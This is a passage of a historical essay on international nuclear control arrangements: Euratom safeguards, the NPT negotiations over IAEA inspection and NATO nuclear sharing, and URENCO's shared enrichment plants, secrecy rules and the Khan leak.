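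The renunciation did not last, because too many people in French politics wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. French negotiators offered not to build a nuclear device for four years, but insisted that every member except West Germany be allowed to continue weapons research in the meantime. The Dutch objected to a separate French military program. The other governments gave way because they needed France, and by April 1956 the negotiators had dropped the requirement to renounce nuclear weapons.

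The six countries signed the treaty on 25 March 1957. It made Euratom the owner of the plutonium and enriched uranium in their civilian industries. This was largely a legal title, since whoever lawfully held the material could still use it freely. The treaty also gave a supply agency first claim on ores and fissile material produced in the six countries, and the sole right to sign supply contracts. West Germany disliked this monopoly and accepted it only with exceptions, for example if supplies ran very short.

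Euratom also had its own inspectors, with access to all relevant places, records and people. They dealt directly with the companies running the plants, without having to go through governments. If a company refused entry, Euratom could go to the European Court of Justice. Euratom could also take fissile material away from a violator.

France kept its weapons program outside these controls through an exemption in Article 84, and tested its first bomb in February 1960. Under the exemption, Euratom could not inspect material that a member was processing for defense or storing at a military site. Euratom owned only material subject to inspection, so it did not own this military material either. Any member could in principle use the exemption, but West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory.

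Ozga finds that Euratom came closer than the IAEA to the ideas of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, however, Euratom did not take over the dangerous plants, and it allowed one member to have a bomb. The six member states could accept this because they were allies and because the state they most wanted to watch belonged to Euratom.

This did not reassure the Soviet government. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the NPT, describes a campaign to stop Euratom before it began. In July 1956 Moscow declared that Euratom would lift restrictions on nuclear work in West Germany and so allow it to make its own bombs. Moscow proposed an atomic organization for all of Europe instead. In March 1957, nine days before the Euratom treaty was signed, the Foreign Ministry warned that a nuclear-armed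 West Germany would become the target of a retaliatory nuclear strike. Timerbaev writes that officials in Moscow knew their counterproposal had no chance. Euratom operated for the next ten years without Soviet consent.

### The American quarrel over self-inspection

In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with enriched uranium and to help its members build American-designed reactors. Such agreements generally gave US officials access to the recipient's sites and records, but Euratom's members wanted their own inspectors to do the checking. The State Department accepted this arrangement, which critics called self-inspection. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, saw Euratom as a step toward a united Western Europe and did not want to weaken it.

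The fiercest critic was Sterling Cole, an American and the first head of the IAEA. In the spring of 1958 he wrote to Eisenhower and to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, arguing that self-inspection undermined the IAEA's main purpose. He expected other regions to demand the same privilege and spoke of a future "Latinatom". According to Ozga, he also complained that Washington was sorting countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

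The Atomic Energy Commission had objections too, and *The New York Times* reported them on 8 June. Bernard Baruch read the report and wrote to Eisenhower the next day to ask for an assurance that Euratom would not be allowed to inspect itself. Eisenhower replied within the week, but his government went ahead.

The critics got very little. Kratzer notes in *IAEA Safeguards* that the negotiators added some nonbinding language to reduce the conflict with the IAEA. In the final agreement, Euratom said it was ready to consult the IAEA about a control system "reasonably compatible" with the agency's own, a commitment Timerbaev calls weak.

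Baruch's objection was serious for a rival like the Soviet Union, which would have had to rely on West Germany's partners, and on West Germans working for Euratom, to report a West German violation. But Euratom's members wanted to keep the IAEA out, partly because they feared industrial espionage. In 1964 Francis Perrin, the head of the French atomic energy program, complained that IAEA inspectors could come from "any country, like Russia". The members especially disliked the possibility of Soviet inspectors, which would have reassured Moscow.

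### Moscow's demand for IAEA inspection

The dispute returned when the superpowers began negotiating the NPT and had to decide who would check compliance. The first American draft, in August 1965, called for safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent", with Euratom as the equivalent. The first Soviet draft had no article on safeguards.

By the autumn of 1966, I. D. Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, had told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was his government's main concern. Seaborg concluded that Moscow would accept compulsory inspection if it did not apply inside the Soviet Union and if the treaty did not treat Euratom as the IAEA's equal. The following April, the Soviets were still insisting that the treaty's inspection article name only the IAEA, according to the US intelligence note *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation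 of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967).

Many American officials privately agreed with the Soviet argument. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said he had no doubt about the quality of Euratom's inspections, but did not know how to convince 120 other countries of it. If six allies could inspect themselves, other groups would ask to do the same, an argument much like one Cole had made in 1958. American officials worried about a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". A Soviet-led agency inspecting East Germany, for example, would have done little to reassure West Germany.

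Euratom's members disagreed about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006), a memoir by one of the American negotiators, describes Belgium and the Netherlands as supporters, West Germany and Italy as doubtful, and France as uninterested. The Soviet Union accepted France as a nuclear-weapon state and did not ask for inspections there, partly because it refused inspections of its own civilian plants. Foreign inspectors would therefore visit West German plants but not French ones, although both countries belonged to Euratom.

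There was also a legal difficulty. According to an internal history of the talks declassified by the U.S. Department of State, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, told his Soviet counterpart that Euratom owned the fissile material and that even host-country officials could not inspect four of its facilities without its consent. If the IAEA signed agreements only with individual governments, it might have no right to enter. If Moscow wanted those facilities covered, it needed the IAEA to sign an agreement with Euratom itself.

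Washington tried several formulas. In March 1967 it suggested giving Euratom and the IAEA three years to work out an arrangement, after which IAEA inspection would apply automatically. Negotiators called this kind of deadline a "guillotine". West Germany rejected the proposal, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable. According to Bunn, the deputy director of the US arms control agency suggested another idea, comparing Euratom's inspectors to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's to outside accountants who check the books. Some European experts were interested, but the governments could not agree.

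Informal talks in Geneva in 1967 produced a solution. Timerbaev suggested that countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other States". This wording would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the NPT having to mention Euratom. The IAEA's statute already allowed agreements with several countries at once, and Latin American governments had just used a similar provision in their treaty on a nuclear-free zone.

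Neither delegation had permission to offer this compromise. Bunn recalls that the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft, while the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the text with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Each said it came from the other's side, and the ambassador's account caused considerable confusion at the State Department.

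On 1 September 1967 the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, formally presented the compromise. It required talks with the IAEA to begin within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, and the resulting agreements to be in force within another 18 months. Officials in Washington noted that inspectors would concentrate more on fissile material than on facilities, which suited Euratom. West Germany and Italy still objected. The Americans revised the text in November, President Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor in December, and the Soviet Union accepted the revision in January 1968. The United States and Britain, but not the Soviet Union, also offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA so that the treaty would look less unequal.

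The American embassy in Moscow thought the Soviet leaders had given way because delay would expose the treaty to more objections. According to Timerbaev, Soviet officials also expected the IAEA to work alongside Euratom by checking its reports and carrying out inspections. They took into account that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want West Germany to have nuclear weapons either, and so had an interest in watching it. These countries' suspicion of West Germany helped to reassure Moscow, but only after it had secured a role for the IAEA.

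### The 1973 verification agreement

The NPT left open how closely the IAEA would inspect. West Germany wanted it to do little more than check Euratom's paperwork, while the Dutch wanted it to do more. The non-nuclear members of Euratom put off ratifying the treaty until they had acceptable terms, which Bunn says gave them considerable influence over the IAEA's general rules for inspection under the NPT. The Soviet Union ratified in March 1970 without waiting for them. West Germany and the other four ratified in May 1975.

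They signed their agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. It is usually known by its IAEA document number, INFCIRC/193. Its official title, which begins *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* (1978), also names Euratom, the IAEA and five other countries without nuclear weapons. France is not a party, and neither is Britain, which had joined Euratom in 1973.

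Under the agreement, Euratom collects records from plant operators, inspects the plants and sends its accounts to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. For example, if Euratom reports that a fuel factory holds a certain amount of enriched uranium, IAEA inspectors can measure some of it before accepting the figure. They usually visit at the same time as Euratom's inspectors and can do part of their work by watching them, with further checks when watching is not enough. The IAEA takes account of how well Euratom's system works, so it does not have to repeat every inspection, but it reaches its own conclusion about whether any material is missing.

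This arrangement is much closer to the accountants of the American proposal than to the self-inspection of 1958. The IAEA also needs consent for each inspector it sends, so Euratom's members could refuse Soviet citizens the agency proposed. The system did not prevent West Germany from acquiring sensitive technology. Brandt had insisted that his country keep the right to enrich uranium if it joined the NPT, and West Germany soon became a partner in the URENCO enrichment consortium.

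### The plan for a shared missile fleet

The Soviet Union could accept a shared civilian nuclear industry with outside inspectors, but it would not accept shared nuclear weapons, even when the United States presented them as a way to prevent a West German bomb.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets would soon reach American cities, and many Europeans doubted that the United States would still fight a nuclear war for them. Some governments considered building their own bombs. In December 1960 the United States proposed a NATO Multilateral Force, or MLF, starting with five submarines armed with Polaris missiles, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. In 1963 President Kennedy changed the plan, replacing the submarines with surface ships. NATO members would own the fleet jointly and crew it with sailors of several nationalities. Coded locks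 on the weapons would prevent anyone from firing a missile without the American President's consent.

Alberque (2017) explains in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that Washington saw the fleet as a measure against proliferation, because it would give West Germany a larger voice in nuclear decisions and remove a motive for the country to build its own bomb. Alberque worked on arms control at NATO when he wrote the history, but he wrote it in a personal capacity.

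Soviet officials thought the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Mixed crews would put West German sailors next to the missiles. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimous decisions with majority votes, "and thus eliminate the US veto". Coded locks could not remove this fear, because the fleet's owners could later agree to change who held the codes without Soviet consent. In December 1964 Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard a multilateral force "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

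Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, had made the plan harder to defend that autumn by suggesting publicly that West Germany and the United States could share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO failed to agree.

American officials could not tell how much of the Soviet protest was sincere and how much was meant to divide NATO. The archives give some support to both readings. In October 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a non-proliferation treaty restrained West Germany. Polish leader Władysław Gomułka was furious and demanded that any treaty explicitly ban multilateral forces. A few weeks later Gromyko told the Americans that Moscow would sign if they dropped the MLF. So the Soviet government was probably more flexible at first than its public statements suggested, and it hardened its position partly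 under pressure from Poland and East Germany.

The fleet was also losing support in the West. France opposed it, Britain proposed an alternative, and the US Defense Department thought the extra missiles unnecessary. Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and in September 1966 Erhard told him that nobody expected a "hardware solution" anymore. Washington therefore had little to lose by the time it gave up the fleet. The episode is good evidence of what the Soviet Union wanted, but it shows less about how much the United States would have sacrificed for a treaty.

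Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered the allies a committee instead of ships. Its members, including West Germany, would discuss nuclear strategy and planning but receive no warheads. Moscow objected to this too in 1965, but dropped the objection the next year as the plan for a missile fleet was abandoned.

### The wording of Articles I and II

The end of the Multilateral Force (MLF) left open what would happen to the American nuclear weapons already in Europe. The first had arrived in September 1954, and there were thousands by 1960. American forces guarded the warheads. Allied forces owned, and trained to use, many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The warheads could be fitted and armed only after the President released them for use in a war.

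The first drafts of the treaty would have treated the fleet and these weapons very differently from the final text.

| Draft | What a nuclear-armed state could not do | Effect on the MLF | Effect on American weapons in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, August 1965 | Transfer weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet, September 1965 | Give non-nuclear states any right to take part in the "ownership, control or use" of weapons | Banned | Possibly banned |
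| Agreed text, December 1966 | Transfer weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever" | Banned if the force owned its warheads | Allowed under American custody |

Within weeks, White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny wrote that he would read the Soviet draft as prohibiting NATO's existing arrangements unless Moscow clearly indicated otherwise. He also guessed that the Soviet Union might give up that language if the United States gave up the MLF.

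Rusk and Gromyko made roughly this trade in New York in September 1966. Gromyko agreed that the treaty should state only what it prohibited and should cover warheads but not their delivery vehicles. He did not ask for a ban on consultation within NATO. Over the following week, Alberque writes, the Soviet negotiators withdrew language against "participation in" nuclear arrangements, against "access" to weapons, against training information and against "emplacement" on allied territory. Both sides also accepted that the treaty would not govern the control of nuclear weapons during a general war.

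The first joint text banned transfers through a military alliance. Johnson and his advisers rejected it at Camp David because they had not yet consulted their allies and did not want to humiliate West Germany. The negotiators then settled on "any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without mentioning one. Seaborg remarked that this wording forbade the missile fleet "without poking the Germans on the nose".

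This wording went into Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a matching ban in Article II. The two articles banned less than Moscow had asked for. Rusk told Johnson that a multinational body with non-nuclear members would still be legal if it did not own the warheads.

The United States wanted its interpretation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on record before its allies signed. On 28 April 1967, it gave the Soviet delegation four questions from NATO members, along with American answers. According to these answers, the treaty did not cover delivery vehicles, planning among allies, or American weapons on allied soil that stayed under American control. Under the last answer, a European state, if one were formed, could inherit British or French nuclear weapons.

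Alberque says the Soviet side received the paper without comment. Timerbaev, who was on the delegation, remembers a firmer response. A month later Roshchin told Foster that his government would not be bound by a unilateral interpretation. But he was objecting to a nuclear-armed European federation, and he did not mention stationed weapons or planning.

According to Timerbaev, the reason for this silence was that the Soviet Union had tolerated American weapons in Europe for years and wanted to be free to keep its own in Eastern Europe, which a ban would also have covered.

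American custody of the bombs probably helped make the existing arrangements acceptable to the Soviet Union, but it is hard to say how much it mattered by itself. West German airmen were already training with aircraft meant to carry American bombs, and the President had to approve any use of a weapon under both these arrangements and the proposed fleet, so the two may have been closer in practice than their legal descriptions suggest. Familiarity with the existing arrangements probably helped too, as did the Soviet interest in keeping the freedom to make similar ones. The fleet was new, and it would have made the allies part owners of the weapons, which might have given them a claim to more control later. The Soviet Union also had nothing similar to protect, since it did not want to share nuclear decisions with its own allies.

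### Russia's later objection

Soviet interest in stationing weapons abroad ended with the Soviet Union. Russia had brought its nuclear weapons home by the mid-1990s, while some American ones stayed in Europe. Russian governments began to press for their removal, and in 2014 Russia began accusing NATO of breaking the NPT. At the treaty's review conference in April 2015, the Russian delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, argued that NATO violated Articles I and II by training personnel from non-nuclear countries to use nuclear weapons and including them in nuclear planning.

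Alberque replies with evidence from the negotiating record. Soviet diplomats proposed bans on training, participation and stationing weapons abroad, but withdrew each one. They received the American interpretation more than a year before the treaty opened for signature, and Moscow did not react when Rusk repeated it to the US Senate in July 1968. Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from Timerbaev, who had represented the Soviet side. In 1999 he called stationing weapons abroad a relic of the Cold War but said it was strictly legal.

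The record leaves some Russian complaints unresolved. Selezneva describes the outcome of 1966 as "an agreement to disagree" and writes that the Soviet Union still believed nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty. The American case also depends on the treaty ceasing to apply once a major war begins, because allied crews might then receive the warheads. Rusk and Gromyko accepted this in private, but the treaty contains no such clause. Some non-nuclear countries have since insisted that its obligations hold in all circumstances.

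The Soviet Union had tolerated the arrangement without approving it in writing, which made it easier for Russia to object almost fifty years later. Russia undercut that objection in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus and train Belarusian crews. He defended the decision by saying the United States had long done the same with its allies.

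## How did URENCO share enrichment plants while guarding the centrifuge?

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to combine their work on the gas centrifuge and build enrichment plants together. Their consortium, URENCO, became the second-largest uranium enricher in the world. The three governments wanted to share the plants and the income while restricting the centrifuge design to a small group of cleared people. The shared plants have lasted more than fifty years, but about five years after the agreement, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor broke the secrecy by taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

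The Soviet Union feared a German bomb, and West Germany held a third of URENCO. Moscow had no seat there, so the partners' rules could reassure it only by making a secret German diversion harder.

### The American secrecy campaign and the decision to pool

In 1954 Brazil asked the Allied authorities that still supervised West Germany for permission to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm. The State Department opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests". Burr (2015) notes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that those machines would have needed many years to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

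After West Germany became sovereign in 1955, Washington had to persuade it to keep centrifuge research secret. Better centrifuges made this urgent. In February 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* warned that as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon be able to build and run a production plant. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that the technology could be kept secret but thought secrecy "worth trying". During 1960 and 1961 the American, British, Dutch and West German governments reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify centrifuge research.

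The West Germans shared Philip Farley's worry about how secrecy would look, so they insisted on keeping the talks confidential. They were furious when an American trade publication printed the details, but they went ahead anyway. Secrecy was tight in the United States, where only 495 people held clearances for centrifuge information in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

The gentlemen's agreement restricted who could learn about centrifuges but did not stop anyone from developing them. By the late 1960s, all three European countries had designs they thought were ready for industrial use, and they expected many new power stations to need fuel. Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research center critical of nuclear power, suggests another motive. The United States supplied almost all of Western Europe's enriched uranium and did not let its customers extract plutonium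 from the used fuel. A European supplier would free those customers from that condition.

Britain also had political reasons. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of British government files, finds that Harold Wilson's government limited the partnership to West Germany and the Netherlands partly to weaken France's leading role in Europe. The government accepted serious friction with Washington to get a European supply of enriched uranium. In public, the technology minister, Tony Benn, stressed cost, telling Parliament in December 1969 that centrifuges would be cheaper than diffusion and competitive with American prices (Hansard, 1969).

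The partners did not fully trust each other at first. In December 1968, most likely on the 17th, all 70 centrifuges in a Dutch test installation imploded. Bannink reports that the Dutch hid the accident from the British and West Germans while the three countries negotiated.

### A German pilot plant on Dutch soil

Each country was to have a pilot plant. Britain put its plant at Capenhurst, an existing enrichment site, while the Netherlands and West Germany both put theirs at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands. Bannink gives two possible reasons why West Germany chose a Dutch site: postwar restrictions on making nuclear fuel in Germany, and the negotiations over West Germany's entry into the NPT. Two earlier Dutch writers, including Jaap Kistemaker, the scientist who started the Dutch centrifuge project, favored the NPT explanation.

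The German pilot plant opened in October 1972 with a capacity of 5 tonnes of separative work (5,000 SWU) a year, in theory just about enough to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium each year. Because the plant stood in the Netherlands, a West German government that wanted to misuse it would have had to do so under Dutch observation or seize it from an ally. The location did much less to limit German knowledge of the centrifuge, since under the plan Benn announced, the company that would design and build the machines had its headquarters in West Germany.

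Moscow's reaction to URENCO is poorly documented. In February 1969 the British MP Frank Judd warned that the project might offer a loophole for the spread of nuclear weapons and increase East-West tension (Hansard 1969). His question shows that people in London expected Soviet concern, but this is weaker evidence than a Soviet protest. The Dutch Communist Party campaigned for years against what it saw as a German route to the bomb, but by then it had its own quarrels with Moscow, so its views cannot be taken as the Soviet government's. Any objections Soviet diplomats made to URENCO left far less trace than their campaigns against Euratom and the NATO missile fleet.

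Moscow had reason to tolerate the project because it had just accepted a non-proliferation treaty that did not ban enrichment, provided that the IAEA would verify West German activities. West Germany signed that treaty in November 1969, three weeks before Benn's announcement. Britain had not publicly made the signature a condition of the project. The foreign office minister Fred Mulley was asked about this in April and replied that signing was a matter for West Germany, but that any agreement would respect Britain's own obligations, according to Hansard (1969).

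American records cover the centrifuge more fully than they cover West Germany's part in the consortium. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission had considered working formally with the Dutch and West German projects. A later RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency warned that it was a short step from reactor fuel to bomb material. That danger existed in any country with centrifuges, including URENCO's future customers as well as its German partner.

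### The Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT took effect. The Almelo treaty entered into force in July 1971. The table lists its main provisions, taken from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971).

| Article | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|
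| I | Joint companies will build and run the plants, and each country may take an equal share |
| II | A Joint Committee of the three governments will supervise them, deciding everything unanimously |
| III | No government will exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership |
| V | All three will follow common rules on classification and security |
| VI | The partnership will not help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get nuclear weapons, and the joint companies will not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs |
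| VII | Euratom's safeguards will apply on the continent and British accounting rules in Britain, plus whatever each country owes the IAEA |
| IX | The three may jointly make agreements with other countries |
| XV and XVII | After ten years a government may leave on one year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards continue until the parties replace them |

The Joint Committee separated political control from business. The companies found customers, signed contracts and ran the plants. Government representatives on the committee decided on safeguards and secrecy, the location of major plants, changes in ownership, and every export of technology, equipment or material from the three countries. They could issue binding orders to the companies. Because each government had one vote and decisions had to be unanimous, any of them could block a sale abroad or a new plant, including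 one in West Germany.

Until 1993 URENCO was mainly a joint sales organization, and the plants remained more or less national. A reorganization that year gave it ownership of all the plants. Government supervision stayed with the committee, which outsiders have had little chance to examine. When the Laka Foundation asked for the committee's papers, an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules took precedence over Dutch law.

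Article VI borrowed the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state and made clear that it covered the URENCO partners themselves. The ban therefore bound West Germany and the Netherlands years before they ratified the NPT in 1975. At first, outsiders had to rely on Euratom and the partners to enforce it, because Euratom's verification agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1977. URENCO opened its first commercial plants, at Capenhurst and Almelo, that autumn.

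The ban was also looser for Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. It stopped the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but Bannink cites a Dutch legal analysis under which Britain could take URENCO's uranium and enrich it further for weapons elsewhere. The British government said that if it did so, it would use only uranium from Capenhurst. In the 1980s Britain built a separate centrifuge plant there for submarine fuel. The Dutch politician Relus ter Beek explained that each country owned the technique and could use it for its own military purposes. The treaty mostly guarded against a German or Dutch bomb and the spread of centrifuges abroad.

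### The Brazilian contract

The Dutch learned how much power their veto gave them when URENCO found its first big export customer, Brazil. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a plant for extracting plutonium. Brazil was a military dictatorship outside the NPT, and it openly reserved the right to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives. In March 1976 the Dutch agreed in the Joint Committee that URENCO would supply the reactor fuel, which required enlarging the plant at Almelo.

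The smallest party in the Dutch coalition then threatened to bring down the government unless Brazil accepted stricter safeguards. Brazil called the demand discriminatory, and the British and West Germans did not want to reopen the terms. According to Bannink, both governments threatened to let the partnership lapse in 1981, when the treaty's ten years were up. West Germany added that if Almelo did not expand quickly, it would have to build an enrichment plant at home.

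A new Dutch government gave way at the end of 1977. In March 1978, 45,000 to 50,000 people demonstrated in Almelo against the expansion, and in June parliament approved the deliveries. Many members believed expanding the Almelo plant would make a plant in West Germany unnecessary. But the Joint Committee had agreed in secret, in 1974 and 1977, that West Germany could have one once URENCO's total capacity reached 2,000 tonnes of separative work a year. The governments approved the German plant in 1978, and it opened at Gronau in 1985.

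Capenhurst eventually took over the Brazilian order, which shrank as Brazil's reactor program fell behind. The dispute shows a weakness in unanimous control, which is that a member's veto is weaker the more it needs the partnership. The Netherlands could veto a sale, but if its partners had left in response, it would have lost its say over German enrichment.

### Khan and the stolen designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied at Delft, took a job in 1972 with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor to Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in URENCO. Khan worked there for about three years and worked briefly as a translator at the Almelo plant. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not return.

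The rules should have kept Khan from seeing confidential information. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, told Parliament in December 1979 that nationals of other countries could see such information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed, and that the Dutch had never asked it to (Hansard, 1979). He added that the Dutch had not told the committee about Khan's departure, or about the apparent breach of security until long afterwards.

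A letter by Shepherd (1979), in *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952*, a British Foreign Office file, passes on a complaint that Khan had received his clearance because he said he intended to become a Dutch citizen, which he never did. The man who complained still thought that little damage could have been done.

Khan's colleague Frits Veerman saw secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and, by his own account, warned people at work from 1974 onward. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the Dutch had known about Khan and that the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could follow him (*Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, in Pakistan's *Dawn*). Lubbers's account calls for some caution because he was speaking from memory about decisions that embarrassed his own government.

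Britain and West Germany received official word only on 16 June 1979, after newspapers and television had reported the story. By then Pakistan had bought much of what it needed in Europe. An American cable published by the National Security Archive describes a report that a firm in Tilburg supplied 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuges in 1976 without an export license. In August 1978 the British company Emerson shipped Pakistan about 20 inverters, devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain restricted exports of such inverters that November. The MP Tam Dalyell argued that officials would have recognized the purpose of these orders sooner if the Dutch had spoken up. He was probably right, though Lamont pointed out that inverters also had ordinary industrial uses and were legal to sell without a license at the time.

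The Dutch government's inquiry, published in 1980, could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets. It concluded that Pakistan had plausibly obtained sensitive knowledge through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and prosecutors did not pursue the case again.

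Pakistan built a centrifuge plant, made highly enriched uranium and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In 2004 Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuges were based on Pakistan's P-1 model, and an official quoted by the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel saw Dutch rather than German "fingerprints" on it. Burr notes that experts disagree about how much time Iran saved by buying from Khan. North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium, so they did not depend on Khan's sales, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges.

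### Would a national program have leaked too?

Khan worked on Dutch machines for a Dutch firm, FDO, under a clearance from the Dutch side. The Netherlands had been developing centrifuges since 1954, and the partners began to pool their technology only in September 1971, according to Hansard (1972). Even without a treaty, FDO could have hired him in 1972. A Dutch nuclear history site, Kernenergie in Nederland, reports that two Czech trainees may have had access to FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968, before the pooling began. The common rules were, if anything, stricter than national ones, because three governments had to approve a foreigner.

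But pooling probably made the loss larger. In 1973 URENCO's technical committee gave up on the Dutch centrifuge, and the Dutch plant at Almelo switched to a German design, the G-2. German know-how was arriving there just before Khan came to translate. Analysts generally trace Pakistan's second centrifuge, the P-2, to a German machine. Each government also enforced the security rules on its own territory, so all three depended on the most careless one. When the Dutch kept quiet, their partners could not protect their own exports.

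Other leaks did not depend on a multinational plant. Between 1985 and 1990, former employees of MAN, the main shareholder in URENCO's German partner, sold Iraq drawings of the TC-11, then one of URENCO's most advanced centrifuges. They had copied the drawings in a German office. The Soviet Union had captured the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe in World War II and put him to work on centrifuges. After his release in the 1950s, he recreated the technology from memory, first in West Germany and then at the University of Virginia.

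A Dutch national program would probably also have lost the Dutch design to Khan, but the German design might have stayed safe for longer. The treaty focused on the risk that a member government would misuse the partnership. It offered less protection against an individual who could carry off drawings, which are as easy to copy as the weights of an AI model.

### Inspecting a secret machine

The need for secrecy also made the plants hard to inspect. IAEA inspectors would want to see the pipes that link the centrifuges into chains, or cascades, because an operator could rearrange them to reach higher enrichment. But the visit could also reveal how the centrifuges work, and the inspectors come from many countries. Operators therefore preferred to keep them outside the cascade halls and let them measure only the uranium going in and coming out. These measurements would detect theft of declared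 uranium, but not whether an operator was also enriching undeclared uranium to weapons grade.

From 1980 to 1983, the three URENCO countries worked on this problem through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the United States, Japan and Australia, which also had centrifuge programs, and with the IAEA and Euratom. The participants agreed that inspectors would measure uranium outside the centrifuge halls and also enter the halls a limited number of times a year without advance warning. The operator had to let them in within about two hours of a request.

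The two hours before inspectors entered gave staff time to cover sensitive parts, but not to rebuild a cascade and remove the evidence. Inspectors followed an agreed route, looked for changes in the piping and could check that the uranium was not highly enriched, all without needing to learn how a centrifuge worked. For a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the plan allowed roughly four to twelve such visits annually.

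All six countries accepted equally intrusive inspections, so none gave its competitors an advantage by doing so. This arrangement reconciled inspection with secrecy, though it could do nothing about a hidden plant built from stolen drawings.

### Black boxes for the United States and France

URENCO later used black-box arrangements to build plants outside the original partner countries. The Treaty of Washington, signed in 1992, let the three governments send the United States the classified information needed to license and build a URENCO plant there, and extended the Almelo treaty's conditions to the Americans. Local opponents defeated the first proposed site, in Louisiana. The plant started up in 2010 at Eunice, New Mexico, fifty years after the United States had asked the Europeans to keep the centrifuge secret.

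France wanted centrifuges to replace its old diffusion plant. Under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, URENCO moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold half of it to the French company Areva (now Orano). ETC develops and makes the centrifuges. URENCO and Orano buy them and compete with each other to sell enrichment.

The four governments supervise ETC through a committee that decides unanimously. Several terms in the treaty, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom* (2007), deal with problems that earlier arrangements had left open:

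- Owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information.
- If a country loses secret information, or has reasonable grounds to suspect a leak, its security agency must promptly tell the other three, investigate, and report the result.
- Any French plant using the centrifuges stays under IAEA safeguards and may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even though France has nuclear weapons.

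*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants as black boxes even to the companies that run them. This is practical because a good centrifuge runs for years without repair, so an operator rarely needs to open one. There are some "gray" areas, because nuclear regulators need certain details to judge whether a plant is safe, and the people who assemble the centrifuges on site have to know something about them. In the United States, a small number of officials and URENCO employees received limited design information for these reasons.

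A third agreement, signed in Paris in February 2011, allowed Areva to build an American plant with ETC's machines, but Areva never built it. The agreement left the Treaty of Washington in force for Eunice, according to the Laka Foundation's copy of the *Treaty of Paris* (2011).

A black box slows the spread of a design, but it does much less to prevent breakout. A government that seized a plant might be unable to build more centrifuges, but it would have thousands of working ones that it could try to reconnect for higher enrichment. That risk mattered little in the United States and France, which had large nuclear arsenals, so their black-box plants are weak evidence that such an arrangement would reassure the rivals of a country without nuclear weapons.

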